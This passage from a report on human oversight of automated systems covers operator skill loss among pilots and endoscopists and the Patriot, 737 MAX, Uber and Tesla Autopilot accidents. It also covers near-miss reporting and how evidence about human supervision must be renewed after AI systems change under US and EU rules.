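A more general approach is to teach pilots what to do in the first moments after any surprise. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre, NLR, developed a technique for this with the airline KLM and tried it on 40 volunteer pilots. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* reports that pilots who used it were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone. The pilots also rated their own abilities highly afterwards, which may make them more willing to use the technique but is little evidence of how well they would perform. NLR found that the training fitted into a normal refresher session, but that pilots would need to repeat it for it to stay effective.

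Operators need general methods like this because there are too many possible emergencies to rehearse. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that the growing number of states an advanced aircraft can be in makes it impossible to write a checklist for each. As a rough illustration, an aircraft with 40 components that can each fail in one way has 780 possible pairs of failures. A pilot who practises 20 of these pairs a year would need 39 years to practise them all, and there are another 9,880 combinations of three.

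### Ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the need for such skill grows as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, often in unusual conditions, and so needs more skill than someone who does the whole job by hand. But operators keep their skills by using them, and the automation has taken away most of their chances to practise.

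Suppose ten operators in a control room deal with 200 faults a year, of which 190 are routine and ten are difficult. Each operator handles about 20. After the company automates the routine ones, each operator handles one fault a year on average, always a difficult one. About a third of the operators handle none in a given year.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant have skills from running it by hand that their successors will lack. Tests given soon after a plant is automated will therefore overstate the skill of later operators.

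People lose some skills faster than others. In an experiment published in 1971, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. Afterwards, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of what came next.

The 747 pilots showed a similar pattern more than 40 years later. They had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft, and 14 of the 16 rarely or never turned off all the automatic guidance to keep in practice. Their hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly sound. Their navigation was much worse. When the researchers took away the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only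 one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

The researchers also switched off the system that announces instrument failures. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, so a test of noticing alone would have passed them all. But only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, while the rest had between four and 13.

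About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Pilots may therefore be able to keep their skills by closely following what the computer does, but the correlation doesn't prove this, and people find it hard to concentrate on a machine that seldom fails. The researchers found weak skills but couldn't measure how much automation had weakened them, because they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation.

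Skill loss in pilots matters for AI because much of the work AI now takes over requires the kinds of mental skills that pilots lost fastest, such as diagnosing problems and planning the next step.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had started using one. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the date of an examination determined whether it was done with AI.

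In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

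The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. But the study was observational and did not assign some centres to adopt AI and others to wait, so other changes at the same time could have caused some or all of the drop.

Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought the heavier workload might explain the result. The patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, though more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but they had no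 record of how long doctors spent looking, which a heavier workload would probably have reduced. The largest drops came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt that skill loss explains the decline. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had only become less skilled at working alone, one might expect detection with AI to be at least as high as before. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain the lower rates in both groups at least as well. A comparison with centres that had lost their screening patients but had not introduced AI would help separate these explanations.

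*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

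| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but after adjustment for differences between doctors, they kept almost none of that gain afterwards.

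The trial does not rule out skill loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is withdrawn. If so, it would be closer to a lapse of attention than to forgotten skill. Doctors at a hospital that stopped using AI would then recover, but the loss could still affect a hospital whose AI failed during a working day.

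Armed forces have the same difficulty in measuring what their people could once do. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would instruct the Pentagon to assess the effect of AI on "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", Arms Control Today reported. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, proposed the measure. To assess that effect well, the Pentagon would have to test soldiers at tasks such as planning a route or identifying a target before their units received AI, then retest them without it a year later. It would also have to compare them with units that did not yet have AI, which will be impossible once every unit has it.

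### Can training make up for poor design?

Manufacturers sometimes argue that a difficult interface is acceptable because trained people will use it, and the experiments partly support this. In the spacecraft task, practice with missed alarms cut overlooked faults from 80% to 18%. Adding a backup alarm that caught only half of the missed faults would have cut them to about 40%. Training may also be the only remedy available this year for equipment already in service.

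A maintained backup alarm works as well after twelve months as on the first day, but the effect of training may fade. The students were tested on the day they were trained, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts. If it wore off within six months and the aid missed an alarm once every two years, most operators would again overlook the fault when it came. Regular refresher courses could prevent this, but the cost of the poor design would then include retraining every operator for as long as the system is in use.

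Training also failed to stop most students from following the aid's wrong diagnosis. A better design might have helped. Checking a diagnosis took several clicks, and the readings soon disappeared. Displaying the relevant readings beside the diagnosis would have made checking much easier, but it would not have helped the students who saw all the evidence and still followed the aid.

Short warning times limit what training can achieve more strictly. The drone in the earlier example hits a power line after 12 seconds and needs 2 seconds to stop. If the alert appears only after 9 seconds, the pilot has one second to respond. Practice can shorten only the pilot's response time, and no course will reliably get it below a second. If the alert appeared after 3 seconds, the pilot would have 7 seconds, and a practised response could succeed.

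Drills make people respond faster, but mainly when they recognise the event as the one they practised. The pilots surprised by familiar emergencies were slower because they first had to recognise what was happening. Drills are more useful when an alarm is distinctive and always means the same thing, because much of the practice is wasted if the alarm is ambiguous. Training therefore works best alongside good design and is least reliable as a substitute for it.

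A manufacturer that still wants to rely on training should have to show test results from ordinary operators who were not told what would happen in the test. If operators get a refresher once a year, they should be tested in the twelfth month, just before the next course, when they remember least.

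## Accident investigations and records from use

Accident investigators can study how operators respond to unexpected faults when lives are at stake, conditions that experimenters can rarely create. They can also compare those responses with what designers had assumed operators would do. People died in Iraq in 2003, on two Boeing 737 MAX flights and on a street in Arizona after organisations relied on operators to catch a system's mistakes without good evidence that they would.

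### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes in identification are much more likely. The Army therefore told crews in its early guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army became confident in it.

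Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of two decades of test reports, found that the Army assumed operators would compensate, but nobody tested this. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and instructors did not teach crews about it. When operators made mistakes in tests, officials often dismissed these as training problems to fix later, but never fixed most of them.

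Training consisted largely of drills in set routines. The Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked for a friendly transponder signal, got no reply and fired. The target was a British Tornado returning to base, and both its crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the contributing factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. Patriot's criteria for recognising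 anti-radiation missiles covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, so a descending aircraft could match them. The battery also lacked the codes for a second transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The British board of inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but on general threats rather than on recognising false alarms. It found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. An assessor who checked only whether crews followed procedure would therefore have passed this crew.

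The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may have different starting points. If the crew had a minute, they could have waited, and the inquiry thought the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Better training would have helped much less if they had only ten seconds.

After this accident, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted place, and the missile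 instead hit a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, killing the pilot.

Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. This is the same kind of mismatch that Rushby found between an autopilot's modes and a pilot's beliefs. Engineers could have looked for it by modelling the firing mode, the launcher status and the officer's beliefs together, but commanders had introduced the standby procedure in the middle of a war.

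An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His view deserves weight because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the warning also gives him an interest in showing that the accidents were predictable.

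The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But the board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, was suited to a heavy missile attack rather than to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

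At that ratio, a large share of the alarms from even very accurate software would be false. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles over 41,000 flights, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust the software would have no reason to expect so many false alarms.

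The panel wanted operators to have more involvement and control, but it also wanted the military to fix the transponders and share information better between air defence systems. More control would have been of limited help to a crew whose display and transponder check both indicated an enemy missile.

When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still frequent. The test unit had attended its training events but had not reached the required standard, so planners rewrote parts of the test to work around this. The later request to release the software mostly left out the operators' problems. Hawley gives one bureaucratic reason such problems persist. A programme manager must produce a plan to correct equipment faults, but the Army's evaluator had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.

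The Army has since added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had a new software function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

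*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement of the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, and counter it immediately. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure and use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

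In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and pilots could see a wheel turning beside them, feel the control column get heavier and notice the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, that failure also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those crews first had to work out which of several problems to deal with, whereas the simulator pilots had only one, with clear signs.

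Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but both Lion Air crews who experienced the fault took about eight, according to the Indonesian accident report summarised in NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had earlier taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and had called the condition "catastrophic".

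That test took place in 2012, and Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers. One slow response does not show how often pilots would respond slowly. But a test pilot is presumably at least as skilled as the average airline pilot, so the result was a good reason to run trials with ordinary crews and all the alerts.

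Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016 the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove mention of MCAS from the crew's operating manual. Boeing argued that the correct response to a runaway stabiliser was the same whatever the cause. A pilot can disconnect the motor without knowing why it is running, but must first recognise that the stabiliser is running away. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway, which made it slower to diagnose.

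The fault occurred on three flights:

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem, and the crew used the cutout switches | They landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not use the cutout switches | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | The crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and they later seem to have restored the power | All 157 people on board died |

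By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered airlines to add the signs of a faulty sensor and the cutout procedure to their flight manuals, but the order did not mention MCAS. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew remembered the cutout switches, but they still had to pull hard on the control column to keep the aircraft level. Testing only whether pilots could name the right procedure would not have revealed this difficulty.

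In a meeting with American Airlines pilots after the first crash, a Boeing official defended the design by saying that MCAS and the trained pilot were both "part of the system". That is a legitimate way to design an aircraft, but it makes the pilot's response a safety component, and Boeing should then have had evidence that it would work under the conditions of the failure. The first Lion Air crew showed that recovery was possible, but they had an extra person to help, and the two crews without one both crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are enough to refute the assumption that any trained crew would quickly recognise the problem and follow the procedure.

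The NTSB stressed that its recommendations analysed only the gap between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed and what the crews experienced, not the pilots' actions. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers of all large aircraft, not just the 737 MAX, consider every alert that could accompany a failure. It also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had already pointed out that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

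AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that investigators found that the airline and its pilots, as well as the design, contributed to the first crash. This finding is compatible with the criticism of Boeing, because a safety assessment has to allow for airlines and pilots of ordinary quality.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

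| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected the woman, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The operator had been looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in an emergency it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

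The car was initially travelling at 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, would need about 60 metres to stop, and so would have to see the woman about three seconds before reaching her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, whereas one second before impact was too late to stop.

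More instruction about the software would probably not have helped. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors, along with fatigue and drugs. It was wrong to assume that someone who knew how to supervise the car would keep doing so. She became distracted even though the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had not supervised its operators effectively and had no adequate way to counter complacency. A camera in the car recorded the operator looking away. A company that regularly checked such recordings could find out how often its operators watched the road on ordinary trips. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which removed a colleague who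 might have noticed the phone.

According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the actions of both the operator and the software symptoms of a deeper problem, Uber's ineffective safety culture. This does not excuse the operator, but replacing her would have left the next operator with the same job and as little supervision. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking functions available while its own software was driving, which gave some protection even when an operator wasn't looking.

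### Tesla Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Uber employed its operators and could have watched them, whereas Tesla sold its Autopilot system to members of the public. Autopilot could steer and control speed, but drivers had to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes in which Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles.

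By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Fourteen people died in those crashes. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for at least ten.

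The average take-over time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined was 2.72 seconds, so many of these drivers had enough time. The problem was noticing the hazard, as in Tempe. With so many crashes, blaming one careless person is also implausible. But the figures don't show what share of Autopilot drivers were inattentive, because they exclude drivers who saw a parked fire engine and braked.

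In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough. Updated cars had continued to crash, drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy, and they could easily reverse some of it. The inquiry was still open in late 2025.

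Crash counts alone will not show whether an Autopilot update worked. If 40 relevant crashes occurred in the year before the update and 30 in the year after, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear fall might have other causes, such as better steering software or drivers using Autopilot less. Many crashes are also missing from the record. NHTSA noted that Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and that only about 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag deployment.

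A more direct test would measure how long drivers look away from the road before and after the update, on the same kinds of road. This would show whether the update changed the behaviour it was meant to change. It would take far less time than waiting for enough crashes to compare, although a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it.

### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

Much less is established about people who review targets that AI proposes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This warning about the process does not establish how long reviewers had for any particular strike or what information they saw, and no published inquiry seems to do so.

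An inquiry would need records of individual decisions, because averages can hide rushed ones. Suppose a team approves 100 targets in ten hours, an average of one every six minutes. If it spent 40 minutes on each of five difficult cases, it had only about four minutes for each of the others. The inquiry would also need to know how many proposals the team rejected, and whether it had evidence that did not come from the system. Extra time helps little if a reviewer can only reread the data that misled the software. The Tornado accident showed how a silent transponder and a wrong symbol can appear to confirm each other.

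Arms Control Today reported that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators could use these records to reconstruct what the software did. To judge what the human reviewer contributed, they would also need to know which screens the reviewer opened and for how long.

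### What investigations can and cannot show

Investigators can establish which assumptions about operators failed, often in enough detail to design the test that was missing.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Trial that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Crews would catch the software's mistakes in identification | Send friendly aircraft with dead transponders towards crews who expect missiles |
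| 737 MAX | Pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down command | Fail the sensor itself, with all its alerts, and use ordinary airline crews |
| Tempe | A trained operator would keep watching the road | Check recordings of operators on routine trips |

The technology for all of these trials existed at the time, but the trials are easier to think of after an accident. An aircraft maker relies on hundreds of assumptions about pilots, most of which hold. An investigator knows which one to examine, while an assessor working before an accident would have to decide which to test. A sensible place to start is wherever the design depends on one person noticing a fault within seconds.

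An accident record can't show how often operators prevent harm. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in Iraq (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Over 41,000 sorties, that is about one accident per 20,000 sorties. Neither figure is the crews' error rate, which depends on how often the software misidentified an aircraft and the crew held fire. There is no public count of those occasions.

Suppose two companies each had 20 crashes last year in which a supervisor failed to correct the software. At the first company, the software made 100 dangerous errors and supervisors corrected 80 of them. At the second, it made 2,000 and supervisors corrected 1,980. The accident records look identical, but the supervisors prevented 80% of crashes at the first company and 99% at the second. A regulator would want to know that the second company has better supervisors and much worse software.

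### Near-miss reports

The missing number has to come from near misses, when something went wrong but nobody was hurt. After one such near miss, the Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018, the captain recorded several alerts in the maintenance log but not the shaking control column or the use of the cutout switches. The next day's crew therefore did not know what had saved the previous flight. A form with a question about what the crew had done to keep control might have given them that information.

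The Army had a similar chance to learn from the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of Patriot crews using automatic mode and nearly shooting down friendly aircraft. If the Army had counted these close calls and recorded why the crews held fire, it would have had evidence about the software and the crews 12 years before the accidents in Iraq.

Operators don't report every near miss, partly because they fear blame. Organisations can estimate how many are missing by comparing two sources. Suppose operators report 60 near misses in a year, engineers who search the system's logs find 100, and 30 events appear in both sets. The operators reported 30% of the events that the engineers found. If they also reported 30% of all near misses, the total was

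*60 × 100 ÷ 30 = 200*

The two sources together contain 130 different events, so about 70 are missing from both. The method assumes that events in the logs are no more likely than others to be reported. In practice, the most dramatic events tend to appear in both sources, so the true total is probably higher.

Operators can report only what they notice, so a reviewer who never learns that they approved a wrong target will not report it. A rise in reports may mean that a system has become more dangerous, or that staff have become more willing to speak up. Managers who treat every rise as bad news will soon get fewer reports. Logs of interventions help, but someone still has to judge whether each intervention prevented harm, was unnecessary or made matters worse.

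The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. Its value as evidence of human control would depend on what counts as a near miss. If units had to report only malfunctions, the repository would omit cases in which a reviewer correctly rejected a target proposed by the software. Analysts could begin to estimate how often human review works if units also had to report rejected targets, along with the reason and the time taken.

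## Evidence after the system changes

A near-miss report, like a test result, describes a system as it was at the time. A useful test report therefore includes the system's version and settings, the operating conditions and who took part. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether the result still applies.

Settings belong on that list because they can matter as much as code. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. The code and training data stay the same, but the recruiters now have to check a longer list that includes weaker candidates. A test of how many bad rankings they caught on the old list is weak evidence of how many they would catch on the new one.

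### The cost of starting again

Suppose the navy in the earlier example updates the software of its anti-missile gun every week. After each update it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that crews stop a wrong engagement in time on at least 99% of occasions. As calculated earlier, this takes 299 independent trials without a failure. Over a year, that makes

*299 × 52 = 15,548*

Testing would take about 50 hours every week at ten minutes a trial. If every trial needed a new crew of three, the navy would need 46,644 sailors a year. It has to update the system less often, make a weaker claim or reuse some evidence from earlier versions.

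Carrying evidence over can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 30 of the 299 trials involved low-flying aircraft, and an update changes only how the gun classifies such aircraft. The testers could keep the other 269 results and rerun only the 30 trials with low-flying aircraft. If every weekly update were this limited, they would need 1,560 trials a year.

The saving depends on the update having changed nothing else, which the testers should check. They could repeat 59 of the 269 supposedly unaffected trials, chosen at random. If the update caused crews to fail in one in 20 of the 269, the sample would have at least a 95% chance of including a failure. This brings the total to 89 trials a week, or 4,628 a year, which is still a lot of work for one gun.

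### When old evidence still counts

Evidence about operators can still apply after a change if the change doesn't affect what they see, what they can do about it or how long they have to do it. Engineers can check much of this without a crew by playing recordings of past exercises through both versions of the system and comparing every symbol, alarm and delay. If the screens match throughout, the old crew trials probably still apply. They may not apply if an alarm now sounds two seconds later, because a crew that had eight seconds to cease fire now has six.

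| Change | Evidence that can carry over | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| A faster database, with the same screens and timing | Crew trials | Tests of the database |
| A reworded alarm | Proof that the cease-fire command works | Trials of whether crews notice and understand the alarm |
| A retrained target classifier | The same proof, and measurements of how fast the gun stops | Accuracy tests, and trials in which crews have to catch mistakes |
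| A move from open sea to a busy strait | Checks of the software against its specification | Trials with realistic traffic |
| Less experienced crews | Tests of the machine alone | Crew trials |

The retrained classifier is the hardest case in the table. With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that an edit to one module cannot affect another. Training adjusts many of a network's parameters at once, so nobody can point to a part that stayed the same. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) found that a new version can make errors the old one did not, even when the data have not changed, because training involves chance. Engineers therefore have to compare the two versions on a large and varied set of inputs, and the comparison covers only those inputs.

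Changing one system can also affect others that depend on it. In a hospital example from Schnurr, one program rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set its alarm threshold on the ward afterwards. The vendor of the rating program retrains it on more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm program was validated with the old ratings. If a patient's rating moves from high risk to low, the program raises an alarm less readily, and a nurse may learn of a deterioration later than before. The alarm program itself is unchanged, and its vendor may not know about the retraining. A hospital would need to test the whole chain, including the nurse, after a change to any part of it.

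### What the law requires after a change

Schnurr explains that, under the Commission's guide to European product rules, a maker can carry evidence over and need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. Rules differ on what should trigger new tests and on whether those tests must include people. The table also covers a bill by Senators Coons and Reed that would put much of the Pentagon's directive into law.

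| Rule | When new evidence is due | Whether it must cover operators |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | After any change that follows the first operational tests | Not expressly, unless the change leads to a full operational test or a new senior review |
| Coons–Reed bill | After three years, or for a variant that is not "substantially similar" | Yes, in the review before fielding |
| EU AI Act | After a "substantial modification" | Only as far as Article 14 requires evidence about people |
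| FDA change control plans | After each change, by a method agreed beforehand | Only if the plan includes users |

#### New operating states in weapons

After a system changes, the Department of Defense's directive requires testers to confirm that "critical safety features" have not degraded, using automated tools whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states, which the directive defines as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. Each new or revised state needs its own additional tests, and a change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move between states, may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Pentagon's test office, which has lost most of its civilian staff, decides how much of this testing to order.

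The matrix works well for a system with written rules. A simple one for the gun might look like this:

| From | To standby | To manual | To automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | Yes | No |
| Manual | Yes | – | Yes |
| Automatic | Yes | Yes | – |

Suppose an update lets crews switch a gun directly from standby to automatic. The answer to whether they can do this changes from "No" to "Yes", so testers know to check whether a crew that only means to get the gun ready might start it firing, as happened with a Patriot battery in 2003.

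An update that retrains the neural network that recognises missiles would leave the matrix unchanged, even if the network began to mistake helicopters for missiles, because the gun would still have the same three modes and switch between them in the same ways. Engineers could not solve this by counting each pattern of active nodes in the network as a state, because even the small collision-avoidance networks described earlier have far too many patterns for anyone to list the moves between them. Testers would learn more from a table comparing error rates before and after the update, by type of aircraft, distance and weather.

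The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the directive as requiring new tests whenever machine learning changes a system's operating state. This cautious reading would make learning in service almost impossible, because a gun that learned from every engagement would need testing after each one.

The directive also calls for tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This is sensible when an enemy has found a weakness. But if engineers can correct a fault overnight and the crew trials take a week, a commander has to accept the known fault, use the untested correction, or switch off automatic mode until the trials are over. The service should work out beforehand whether its ships could defend themselves without automatic mode.

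#### A three-year limit

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced by Coons and Reed, would make each verification valid for three years. After that, a weapon in service would need a new review "as if it had not been deployed". Reviewers would again have to confirm that its interface, doctrine and training allow human judgment. This is the clearest demand in these rules for repeated evidence about operators.

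However, the bill would treat a "substantially similar" variant as already verified. A weapon updated weekly would go through 156 versions in three years. Each might be very similar to the one before, but the last might have little in common with the first. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing every version with the one they verified.

The bill has another weakness. It copies the directive's clauses on operating states but exempts supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment. The directive exempts such weapons only from the senior reviews, but the bill would also exempt them from its testing clauses and its three-year limit. Patriot would probably be exempt, so the duty to re-test it would still come from a directive that the department can rewrite.

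#### Changes that a provider plans in advance

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23), in the amended text printed by Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning in use does not need a new assessment for changes the provider determined in advance and documented. The provider must also describe these changes in the instructions to deployers.

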